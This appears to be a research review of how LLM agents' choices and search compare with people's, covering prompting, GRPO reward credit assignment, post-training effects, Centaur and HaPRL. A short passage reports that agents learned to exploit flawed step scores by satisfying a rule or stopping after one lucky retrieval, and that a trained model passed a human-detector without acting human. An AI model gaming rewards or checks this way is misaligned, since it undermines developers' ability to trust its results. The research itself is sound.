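A KS distance of 0.31 may be closer to the best achievable score than it appears. Two random samples of 30 numbers from the same distribution have a KS distance of roughly 0.2 on average, so even a perfect copy of someone's pricing habits would score about 0.2.

The KS distance also ignores which round each price came from. Suppose a person sets a price of 10 whenever there is one buyer and 60 whenever there are ten, and the two cases are equally common. An agent that does the reverse has a distance of 0 from that person, although it gets every round wrong. To test whether an agent has learned someone's strategy, an experimenter also needs to compare choices round by round.

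Ellis and Huang showed agents a person's past lottery choices, and the agents correctly predicted 74% of that person's new ones. How good 74% is depends on how consistent people are. Someone who would choose differently one time in five when facing the same lottery again can't be predicted correctly more than 80% of the time.

Predicting a person's choices accurately can also conflict with reproducing their variety. For the shopper who accepts the default kettle in 90 of 100 choices, an agent that always accepts it matches the shopper's choice 90% of the time. An agent that accepts it at random 90% of the time matches only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A developer building a personal shopper might prefer the first agent, while a researcher simulating a crowd needs the second. The low variety that Feng and colleagues found is therefore a serious fault in simulation, which was their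 concern, but sometimes not a fault in an agent that serves one user.

One problem in the basket game was that each model was a single decision-maker compared with a crowd. Giving each agent a different person's record reduces this problem. Forty records give the agents forty different starting points, so they may not all accept the same bad default. They still might, though, because four of the models in the basket game accepted every default even when given records from people who had declined defaults.

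### Describing the task instead of showing decisions

Records of human choices are often unavailable, especially for a new task. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* tests two additions to the prompt that contain no examples of such choices. "Context formation" describes the experiment, including the other participants' conditions. "Context navigation" explains how to reason about the decision. The researchers compared the ordinary instructions alone, the instructions with context formation, and the instructions with both additions.

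They used three experiments that other researchers had already run with people. In the simplest, shoppers say whether they would buy a grocery item at prices from zero to twice the usual price. People buy less as the price rises. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o often declined free products because it took a price of zero for a mistake or a trick. When told in the prompt that the experimenters were varying the price, GPT-4o bought the cheapest items almost every time and the most expensive about 40% of the time.

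The second experiment is about queues. Each participant has $4 and can buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Waiting costs $1 per period, and the wait grows by one period with each earlier purchase. In one version, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, half of the participants know it, so a queue suggests that informed buyers thought the product was good. Compared with the first version, people in the second bought less often when nobody was waiting, and longer queues put them off less.

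With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o subtracted the wait from the $1.75 average value and bought only when the wait was one period, without accounting for what other buyers might know. Describing the two versions in the prompt did not change this. The human pattern appeared only when the prompt also told the model to start with a belief, consider what the visible cue suggests, and update the belief before deciding.

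The third experiment simulates crowdfunding. Inventors know whether their invention is good, but investors don't. An inventor can promise investors a bonus if the project fails to attract enough money, and this promise is riskier for an inventor with a bad invention. In the human experiment, good inventions with a bonus won funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer one than when bonuses were assigned at random.

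The table lists the least help that each model needed to reproduce the human finding.

| Model | Grocery prices | Queues | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Description | Description and reasoning | Description and reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | Description | Description and reasoning | Neither |
| GPT-5 | Description | Description | Description |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Description | Description | Description |

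GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did not need the advice on reasoning. Claude reproduced the crowdfunding result without help, but its written reasoning differed from how people decide, so the researchers did not consider this full alignment.

A finding counts as reproduced here if the effect is statistically significant and in the same direction, which is an easier test than matching its size. In the queue experiment, GPT-4o's reluctance to buy when nobody was waiting had an estimated coefficient of −0.42 with both kinds of help, compared with −1.14 in the original study with people and −0.84 and −1.09 in two repeats. Its coefficient for the effect of longer queues was 1.60, compared with 0.85 in the original and 0.22 and 0.69 in the repeats. A firm that used these simulated shoppers to decide how many tills to open would get the direction of these effects right but misjudge their size.

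The prompts also gave the models information and instructions that the participants lacked. Experimenters usually don't tell people about the other conditions, because that knowledge could change their behaviour. The crowdfunding prompt told models to state probabilities and apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, which few people do when deciding where to put a dollar. A model can therefore match people's choices without reasoning the way they do.

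The advice on reasoning also needs a source. For a published experiment, a researcher can write it from the explanation in the original paper. For a new one, the researchers recommend basing it on pilot studies in which people think aloud, or on the theory under test, and revising the prompt as results come in. A simulation can't provide independent evidence for a theory that its prompt already contains. If the advice comes from pilot studies, the developer still needs human data, although as a summary rather than raw records.

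Both models that managed without this advice reason step by step before answering, so the researchers credit the models' training, which rewards structured reasoning and answers that a program can check. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compares already trained models that differ in many other ways.

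## Training experiments: optimising agents for results

Training changes the model's weights, unlike records in a prompt, so the agent carries the habits it learns into every shop. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a standard way to post-train language agents, which is reinforcement learning from results that a program can check. Such training can teach an agent to buy better kettles, but whether it also changes how the agent looks for them depends on how the training method credits earlier steps for a reward at the end of a run.

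### How a reward at the end changes each step

Developers often use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which repeats four steps over many tasks:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Its choices are partly random, so the runs differ.
2. A program scores the end of each run, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program gives each run an "advantage", which compares its score with the scores of the other runs.
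4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights. Every step in a run with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every step in a run with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose an agent shops for a kettle four times and scores 1 if the kettle suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. If it succeeds twice, its average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.58.

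| What the agent does | Result | Score | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first kettle without opening a page | Suits the user by luck | 1 | +0.87 |
| Reads the price, guarantee and reviews, then buys | Suits the user | 1 | +0.87 |
| Reads the price, guarantee and reviews, then buys | Arrives faulty | 0 | −0.87 |
| Buys the first kettle without opening a page | Doesn't suit the user | 0 | −0.87 |

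The lucky purchase and the sound search that succeeded get the same credit. If the group contained only those two runs, both would have an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

Luck matters less over many runs. Suppose the agent buys at once in half of them and searches carefully in the other half. If buying at once succeeds 50% of the time and searching succeeds 90% of the time, their average advantages are about −0.44 and +0.44, so training reinforces searching. But if the training shop usually lists a good kettle first and both approaches succeed 90% of the time, both advantages average 0. The agent learns to search only if skipping the search lowers its success rate in the training shops. Training on the basket game's defaults could also fail to teach the agent to search, since models earned about 177 points by accepting them at once.

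An agent can also learn nothing because it always fails. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, every run failed in 9 of the first 16 groups of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 14 of 16 groups in WebShop, a simulated shop. When all scores are 0, GRPO gives a nearly successful search the same credit as a hopeless one.

### Crediting individual steps

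*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls giving every step the same advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter runs. It works less well when an agent takes dozens of steps. *R³L* (2026) points out that a mistake at the last step also penalises the correct reasoning before it. To avoid this, it compares two runs that start identically and trains only on the steps after they diverge.

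Other methods score each step separately, which is a form of process supervision. *TRACE* (2026) describes earlier work that defines a step's reward as the change in the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer. Suppose a shopping agent starts with a 40% chance of buying the right kettle. Reading the guarantee raises this to 70%, reading about the colour leaves it at 70%, and reading the reviews raises it to 90%. The three steps earn rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.2. An agent that buys immediately earns no reward for reading, even if it happens to choose the right kettle.

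Scoring an agent's individual steps during training can improve both its results and its exploration. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a model to predict success from a partly finished run and uses the predictions to score the steps. It reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five agent benchmarks. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, a general-purpose model estimates the probability that each step made progress. Agents trained with these estimates explored instead of going in circles, and reached the goal in fewer steps than agents trained with GRPO alone.

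These scores need careful design, because agents exploit their flaws. When the researchers replaced the general-purpose model with a simple rule, agents learned to satisfy the rule with actions that didn't help with the task. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) identifies another flaw. If a developer divides the gain from searching by the number of searches, an agent scores best by stopping after "a single lucky retrieval". The paper therefore measures the gain over three searches, however many the agent makes.

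Step scores remove much of the effect of luck, but they still measure a step by how much it helps the agent succeed. A shopper who reads the reviews first out of habit would get no credit for reading them first.

### What post-training does to human-likeness

The first clear sign that models overestimate human rationality came from gambles. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025; first released in June 2024) asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, such as a sure $5 against an even chance of $10. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value. The correlation was 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions when it reasoned step by step about what a person would choose. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to people's actual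 choices.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, the models inferred what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. A user may therefore find an agent's assumptions about human behaviour natural even when they are wrong.

All five models had already been post-trained, so the study could not show whether post-training was the cause. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tests this with 120 pairs of models. Each pair has a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version of it post-trained by the same organisation. The researchers gave both models the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and measured the probability each assigned to each option. The model whose probabilities correlated better with the human choices won the comparison.

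The main data are 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In one game, a seller describes a product of unknown quality in each of 20 rounds, and a buyer decides whether to trust the description. The researchers also tested games played only once and choices between lotteries. They left out pairs of models if neither predicted people's decisions even moderately well, or if either put too little probability on the available options.

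| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Buying from a seller over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two-player games repeated for 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-player games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Even in the longer games, the post-trained models predicted the opening round better than the base models did. In bargaining, they won 61 pairs to 32 in round one, but the base models won 82 to 4 from round two onwards, when people were responding to how the other player had treated them. The researchers suggest that post-training steers models towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the retaliation and bluffing that people often use. The post-trained models' predictions for one-off games were also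 closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theory solution, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Prompt format does not explain the result, because base models still won by about five to one when both models received identical prompts. But the human players faced language-model opponents, which may have changed how they played. It is also unclear which result applies to search. A shopper's next step depends on what they have already seen, as in the longer games, but a shopper has no opponent to retaliate against.

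A post-trained model can predict people better than its base model does and still overestimate how rational they are, so the lottery result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding.

"Post-training" in these comparisons covers several kinds of training, most of which reward answers that people like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared these kinds by measuring how much probability models assigned to what each of 208,021 participants did in hundreds of psychology experiments. Reasoning training, which rewards correct answers and so comes closest to outcome optimisation, reduced human-likeness by 0.14 on average (Cohen's d). Training to follow instructions reduced it by 0.11, and training to process images by 0.07.

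These effects are small (researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small), but they appeared in almost every comparison. They also grew across generations of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The gap between the base and instruction-trained versions was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, so the wider gap does not mean the newest assistants are less human-like than the old ones.

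Less varied answers alone would not explain why post-trained models match human choices less closely than base models, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also pick the most common human answer less often. The drop was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, where post-training may replace common human errors with correct answers.

Whether more capable models become more or less human also depends on the task. According to Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more as humans do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. An agent built on such a model might dislike losing money as much as its user does, yet give a more accurate estimate of the chance that a kettle is faulty. That would suit the user better than an agent with rational preferences and human errors in its beliefs.

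### Training a model to act on its own beliefs

A reward for results penalises a good decision that turns out badly. Another approach is to judge a decision by what the model believed when it made it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, call a model coherent if it keeps the same belief when only the stakes change, and takes the action that its belief and the stakes imply. In their setting, the model should act if the probability of an event is at least

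threshold = cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose a guarantee costs £3, and a kettle that breaks without one costs the user £30. Buying the guarantee needlessly wastes £3, while not buying it when the kettle breaks leaves the user £27 worse off. The agent should therefore buy only if the chance of a fault is above 3 / (3 + 27), or 10%. An agent that estimates a 5% chance should decline. It is incoherent if it estimates 5% and buys the guarantee, or if its estimate jumps to 15% when the £30 appears on the page.

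The researchers tested six small models, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, on questions drawn from 20 public datasets, such as whether a student would drop out. They asked each model five times for a probability, without mentioning any stakes, and averaged the answers. Then they presented the same evidence with five sets of costs and eight kinds of wording. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given.

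The training examples paired each decision with the model's own average probability and the action it implied. They did not depend on the student's actual outcome, so luck could not affect the training signal. A second exercise withheld one or both costs and taught the models to name what was missing instead of deciding.

| Measure, for models answering without reasoning | Before training | After training |
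|---|---|---|
| Average shift in belief when stakes appear, beyond random variation | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which | 11% to 43% of cases | 85% to 99.7% |
| Decisions contradicting the stated belief, in unfamiliar kinds of wording | 25% to 50% across all wordings | 16% to 43% |

The models' ability to apply the costs carried over better to new subjects than to new wordings, while their beliefs stayed steadier with new wordings than with new subjects. Models trained to write out the calculation made the fewest errors, and the three strongest misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. But when tested on a class of wording absent from training, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when prompted to reason. They had learned the calculation partly as a response to particular phrases.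 This weakness matters for an agent that reads sellers' pages, because shops can phrase an offer in many ways.

Yamin and colleagues did not compare the models with people, and coherence could move the models' choices closer to people's or further away. Coherence training may make a model that often contradicts itself more predictable to its user. But people break the rules of expected utility theory, and Ellis and Huang's lottery subjects could stand by their choices even when they did so. Many people would also buy the £3 guarantee at a 5% risk because they dislike worrying. If peace of mind is worth £2 to them, the guarantee effectively costs £1, the threshold for buying falls to about 3%, and buying is the coherent choice. Coherence training can teach an agent to apply a user's values consistently once it knows them, but not what those values are.

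### Agents that repeat their training routes

In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested agents that look for objects in simulated houses. They trained a model on records of expert searches, then put it in houses with similar layouts but the objects in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited rooms in an order it had learned in training. More than half of the failures happened on these routes.

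Comparing only an agent's routes can mislead developers who are testing for a stable search strategy. An agent that always checks the kitchen, then the bedroom, then the hall would look stable on this test, but a good rule for choosing where to look next produces different routes when the evidence differs.

Suppose a mug is in one of four rooms, with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. An agent that starts with the most likely room and works down searches 1.7 rooms on average. If clues in a house reverse the probabilities, an agent that follows the clues still searches 1.7 rooms on average, while one that repeats its old route searches 3.3. Only the first agent still follows the rule of searching the most likely rooms first, and doing so changes its route. A test of stability should therefore change the evidence and check whether the agent's search order changes as its rule requires.

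Bae and colleagues' remedy works at inference time. The agent tracks how likely the object is to be in each place, predicts what it would see there, and checks the place with the highest expected information gain. In unfamiliar ALFWorld houses, its success rate was 85.3%, compared with 71.6% for an agent trained only on expert searches. In successful searches, its uncertainty about the object's location also fell more than twice as much.

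The agent that repeated its routes had learned by copying experts, so the result is not direct evidence about rewards. Rewards could teach the same habit, because every step of a successful route gets credit, including steps that succeeded only because of where the objects were. But learning by trial and error may instead weaken the habit. Bae and colleagues compare their method with ETO, which trains agents through their own exploration. In ALFWorld, ETO's success rate fell only from 77.1% in familiar houses to 76.4% in unfamiliar ones, while the copying agent's fell from 79.3% to 71.6%. In VirtualHome, another simulated home, ETO's rate fell by 6.5 points and the copying agent's by 7.2, so trial and error helped much less there. Success rates also don't show whether the agents changed their routes.

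### Teaching models to explore

If rewards for results don't reliably produce good search, a developer can try to teach search directly. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do this with bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. For example, a shop assistant has to decide which jacket to recommend to each new customer. Recommending the current favourite earns more now, but trying another jacket may reveal a better one.

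The researchers' teacher was an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). It scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for being little tried, and picks the highest score:

score = average reward + α √( log t / n )

Here t is the number of choices so far, n is how many times the algorithm has tried this option, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 0.5 and t is 104. A jacket that sold 60% of the time in 100 tries scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71. One that sold twice in four tries scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, so UCB recommends it next, although its average is lower.

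Nie and colleagues compared each model and method with all the others across 16 bandit problems, and counted how often each earned significantly more than its rival. Gemini 1.5 Flash won 27.7% of its comparisons when it saw only its own past choices and rewards. With five examples of the UCB algorithm's play in the prompt, it won at most 50.2%, and fine-tuning on records of UCB's play raised this to 65.6%. UCB itself won 90.6%. Examples in the prompt made the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Fine-tuning Flash on problems with five options also raised its win rate on harder problems with 20 options, from 34.0% to 48.4%.

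The researchers also measured how Flash explored without fine-tuning when it received summaries of its past results or UCB's calculations. The calculations gave it the average and the bonus for every option, so it only had to add the two and pick the option with the largest total. Yet it chose the best option 14.4% of the time in the first 100 steps and 16.8% over 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%. Early on, Flash also tried its least-used option far less often than UCB did. Nie and colleagues conclude that Gemini's performance did not come from meaningful exploration. Without these measures of exploration, a developer could have mistaken higher earnings for better search.

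Later work suggests that exploration remains hard to teach. The subtitle of *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes an "emergent exploitation bias" in models trained on bandit problems, a tendency to stay with options that already look good. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of words in a problem bias how models explore. For example, an agent might keep trying a kettle called "Premium" because of its name. The reasoning models that Guiomar and colleagues tested with four buttons had a related weakness. While gathering evidence, they pressed the most probable button much less often than people did.

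UCB is also a poor model of a shopper. Its bonus keeps the algorithm returning to neglected options because it is designed for long runs, in which each discovery helps with later choices. Someone buying one kettle gains little from exploring for future purchases. A model that copied UCB perfectly would suit a shop that makes thousands of recommendations, but it would search too much for a customer who needs only one.

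### When better results are enough

Optimising for outcomes is best justified when a program can check the result and the agent will work in conditions like those it was trained in. A person who asks for a reliable, cheap kettle gains nothing from an agent that stops searching after three pages because most shoppers do. Where poor search leads to failure, rewarding results can also improve how the agent searches, and scoring individual steps can do this faster. Rewarding results may help explain why some reasoning models handled random suggestions in the basket game about as well as people did.

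The evidence against relying on payoff training to make agents search like people varies in strength. Under its formula, GRPO can favour human search only if human search earns more. The experimental evidence is less direct. The post-training studies mostly measure how well models predict people's choices, not whether they choose the same way. The agents that repeated their routes learned by copying experts, and the models in the bandit experiments learned from an algorithm. None of these experiments trained an agent on payoffs alone and then compared its search with people's, so they don't show whether such training moves an agent towards human search or away from it, or how far.

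Shopping also differs from tasks with exact answers or simulated houses because the result that matters to the buyer may take a year to appear, as when a kettle's element fails or its lid breaks. A developer who can't wait that long has to reward something available at the checkout, such as the price and the customer rating. Agents in simulated shops already follow ratings far more rigidly than people do, and a reward based on ratings would make them more rigid still. The developer can also see immediately, from the pages an agent opened, whether it checked the guarantee.

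## Training experiments: learning from records of human choice and search

Cherep and colleagues' conclusion concerns agents trained for good results and agents given human records in the prompt. A developer can also train a model on the records, so that what it learns stays in its weights. The simplest records list what people chose, and fuller ones also include what people looked at before choosing.

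### Centaur and ten million choices

The best-known model trained on human choices is Centaur, which Guiomar and colleagues tested in their four-button task. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) gathered the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote the experiments as plain-text transcripts and named the collection Psych-101. Each transcript gives the instructions, then describes every trial and the key the participant pressed. In one, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and reads how many points each press won or lost.

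The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They kept its weights fixed and trained a set of new weights 0.15% as large. Training raised the probability only of the keys that people had pressed, so Centaur learned to predict their responses and not the wording of instructions.

The team kept back one participant in ten for testing and scored each model by its negative log-likelihood on these participants' choices, the average of −ln P(actual choice), where lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialist models psychologists had built for particular kinds of experiment 0.56. The table gives these scores as typical (geometric mean) probabilities and adds three tests on tasks that differed from the training data.

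| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around a familiar game | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three slot machines) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur outperformed the specialist model in every experiment that had one, with a single exception. It also gave some information about people's thinking, not only their choices. People usually take longer when they are less sure, and a statistical model that used Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for one that used Llama's.

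### Predicting the next choice and playing a whole game

In these tests, Centaur predicts one choice at a time, given everything the person did beforehand. An agent has no such record of a person's behavior, because it made the earlier choices itself.

Suppose people buy tea every week, stay with the same shop while the tea is good, and change shops after a stale packet, which turns up one week in ten. A model that always predicts last week's shop is right 90% of the time. If the model buys the tea itself for 30 weeks, it never changes shop, while a person changes about three times. The KS distance between the model's and people's distributions of the number of changes is 0.95. A model that gives a 10% probability to changing, and samples its choices from its probabilities, would change as often as people do, but its changes would not be tied to stale packets. When the model's own earlier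 choices replace the human record, its errors can also compound.

Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete three experiments from start to finish, feeding its own choices back into its record. In a game with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and it tried uncertain machines about as often as they did. In another game, some people repeat moves that were rewarded, others work out how their moves lead to rewards, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same variety. In the third experiment, players predict what someone else will choose. Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players 35% of the time. People had also been worse at predicting artificial players.

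This is much better evidence of human-like behaviour than the prediction scores. But the training data included other participants' choices in the slot-machine game and in a version of the game about working out moves. The four-button task, in which Guiomar and colleagues found Centaur no better than comparable Llama models, was presumably unfamiliar. It also required Centaur to choose its own evidence, the part of a decision that next-choice prediction tests least.

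### Whether Centaur uses the task description

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the records and makes little use of the task itself. They changed its input on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. One version left out the instructions. Another replaced them with an instruction to output the letter J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text contained. A third kept only the keys the person had pressed.

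Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks without the instructions and with the misleading order. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. An earlier test by Xie and Zhu, which Liu and Ding cite, also found that Centaur was well ahead of the specialist models when the instructions lacked crucial information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. They add that it predicted people better with the original text than with any altered version, so it must use some of what they removed.

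Removing the instructions takes away less information than it seems to. In one task, after a participant presses J, the transcript shows what they would have earned by planting the tree, so a reader can work out that J means "reject". The misleading instruction to press J every time is also a doubtful test, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the participants in these records had not done so. A person asked to guess their next key would also ignore the instruction.

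The result from the version with only key presses is harder to explain away. Liu and Ding suggest that people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses gives the model a superficial cue. This habit helps predict a long series of key presses, but it doesn't help an agent decide which of two kettles to buy.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model that predicts people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms. It also argues that anyone who tests a fine-tuned model has to examine its training data carefully. The team behind Centaur had not answered questions about the newer criticism when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. When Centaur came out, Binz said that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community", as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*.

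The Nature article reports that Centaur also predicted people better than Llama in tasks absent from Centaur's training data, so simple memorising of the test experiments can't explain its advantage. Centaur could still be relying on shortcuts, since a habit such as repeating a choice that paid off carries over easily from a game with two slot machines to one with three.

A model that predicts people's choices well can help researchers find out how people decide, even if it works differently inside. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products after reading the verdicts of four experts. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Given the records, DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people count positive verdicts and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers then examined the choices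 that Centaur predicted but this rule missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive verdicts but a positive one from a more reliable expert. A weighted mixture of counting verdicts and following the most reliable expert fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The agents in the ABxLab shop, by contrast, seemed to work through a ranked list of cues.

### Telling people from agents by how they play

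A record of choices also contains evidence of the process that produced them. Two examples are the win-stay rate, which is how often a player repeats a choice that has just won, and the lose-shift rate, which is how often the player changes after a loss. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) measured such features in 30 tasks of under a minute each, most of them classics of cognitive psychology. It compared 97 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and agents used the same browser pages, but the agents saw them as screenshots.

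The agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier to distinguish people from agents using the process features and another using only the score. They evaluated the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random agent run as more agent-like than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

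| Tasks | AUC with process features | AUC with the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 on which agents matched people's scores | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 on which they did not | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On the matched tasks, the score was almost useless, but the process features worked as well as before. In one image puzzle like those websites use to block bots, people and agents did equally well but clicked the tiles in different orders.

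The comparison somewhat favours process, because each classifier had several process features but only one score. The agent runs came from just three models, which appeared in both the training and the test data. A classifier could do well by learning the quirks of those three, so the 0.88 might not hold for other models. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in telling people and machines apart.

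### Training on the measured habits

Rmus and colleagues then tried to remove the difference through training, using three tasks that they could present as text. Two were short versions of the Iowa Gambling Task and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The third resembles a very small basket game: the player sees two rows of five hidden tiles, spends points to turn tiles over, and says which row has the higher average.

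They fine-tuned five open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Action-level training raised the probability of each choice that a person had made. It sets no target for the game as a whole, so small departures at each step can add up to a game that no person would have played. Process-level training added a penalty for this:

loss = action loss + λ Σ wₖ ( (fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ )²

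Here fₖ is the model's value for process feature k over a whole game, μₖ is the human average, and σₖ is the standard deviation among people. The weight wₖ sets how much feature k counts, and λ sets how much the whole penalty counts. Suppose people change decks after 60% of their losses on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that changes after 90% of losses is 1.5 standard deviations away, so its penalty before weighting is 1.5² = 2.25. At 70%, the penalty falls to 0.25.

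During training, the software calculates the features from the model's probabilities. If the model has just drawn from deck C and now gives deck C a probability of 30%, its tendency to repeat itself counts as 0.30 for that draw. To continue the game, the software picks a card at random according to the probabilities. It averages the feature values over the whole game.

The table gives the average distance from people across features, in Cohen's d. The figure in brackets is the share of games that a classifier labeled as human. The classifier was trained to distinguish people from GPT-5, Gemini, Claude and the models before fine-tuning.

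| Training | Features in the penalty | Other features of the same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | 0.40 (42%) | 0.38 (34%) | 0.62 (17%) |
| Process-level | 0.22 (66%) | 0.36 (39%) | 0.66 (20%) |
| Centaur, for comparison | 0.44 (44%) | 0.40 (43%) | not applicable |

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were much further from human play, at 1.07 to 1.65, and passed for human in at most 8% of games. So training on human records made models play more like people, and directly penalising unusual habits had the largest effect. Centaur had no special training for these three tasks but came about as close to human play as the models with action-level training, although Claude was closer than Centaur in card sorting.

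The penalty mostly improved only the features that the researchers had included in it. On other features of the same task, process-level and action-level training gave nearly equal results, except in two of the five models, where process-level training did worse. It left those features at a distance of 0.52 from people in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.23 for action-level training, and at 0.55 compared with 0.36 in the 70-billion-parameter model. On a different task, 3% to 18% of the models' games passed for human before fine-tuning, and both kinds of training left the models little better.

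The penalty also compares the model only with the human average. If half of all people always changed decks after a loss and half never did, a model that changed half the time in every game would incur no penalty, even though it resembled no one. This problem seems to have been limited in these tasks. For the features in the penalty, process-level training still did better by 0.14 to 0.34 on a measure that also compares the spread of behaviour, where 0 means identical distributions.

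The largest model's results show why a detector makes a poor target. After process-level training, its games passed for human 90.5% of the time, more than any other model's, yet its distance from people (0.40) was the greatest of the five. The classifier had learned what separates people from ordinary models, so a model could pass by becoming unlike ordinary models without behaving like people.

### Scoring an agent's search against a person's

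Penalizing chosen features requires the developer to know in advance which ones matter. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a person's whole search as the reference. Its agents answer questions about large, detailed images, such as what is written on a distant sign, by repeatedly choosing a region to enlarge and looking at it, up to six times.

One annotator answered 1,104 of these questions while software logged every pointer movement, pause and zoom. This took about a minute and a half per question, or 27.6 hours in all. The researchers condensed each log into a short text that lists the regions the annotator inspected, in order, and what they found there. Training then ran as follows:

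1. The agent attempts a question eight times.
2. A judging model, whose weights never change, compares each answer with the correct one. A wrong answer earns 0.
3. If the answer is right, the judge reads the agent's search next to the human record for the same image. It gives marks from 0 to 1 for following the question, finding the evidence, making progress, using the zoom sensibly and explaining the steps concisely.
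4. A weighted average of the five marks becomes the reward, and GRPO adjusts the agent's weights.

The agent never sees the human record. The judge uses it as a guide to what a sensible search of that image involves, but doesn't require the agent to make the same moves.

Rewarding the search as well as the result gives less credit to lucky guesses. Suppose one run finds the sign and reads it, earning 0.9, another enlarges the wrong regions but guesses correctly, earning 0.3, and two runs answer wrongly, earning 0. GRPO's advantage formula gives the good search +1.41, the lucky guess 0 and the wrong answers −0.71. With a reward for results alone, the good search and the lucky guess would both get +0.87.

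Chen and colleagues compared this method with the same training with a reward only for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy over six test sets.

| Model | Before any agent training | Rewarded for results only | Rewarded by HaPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 40.1% | 34.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 43.0% | 44.3% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 4 billion | 40.2% | 43.0% | 45.4% |
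| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 8 billion | 42.1% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

HaPRL did better with every model on every test set. Before training with either kind of reward, the researchers had used example searches to teach the models to use the zoom tool, which lowered their accuracy. Part of HaPRL's advantage came from recovering that lost accuracy. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen model with a gentler version of that first step, HaPRL's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 5.9.

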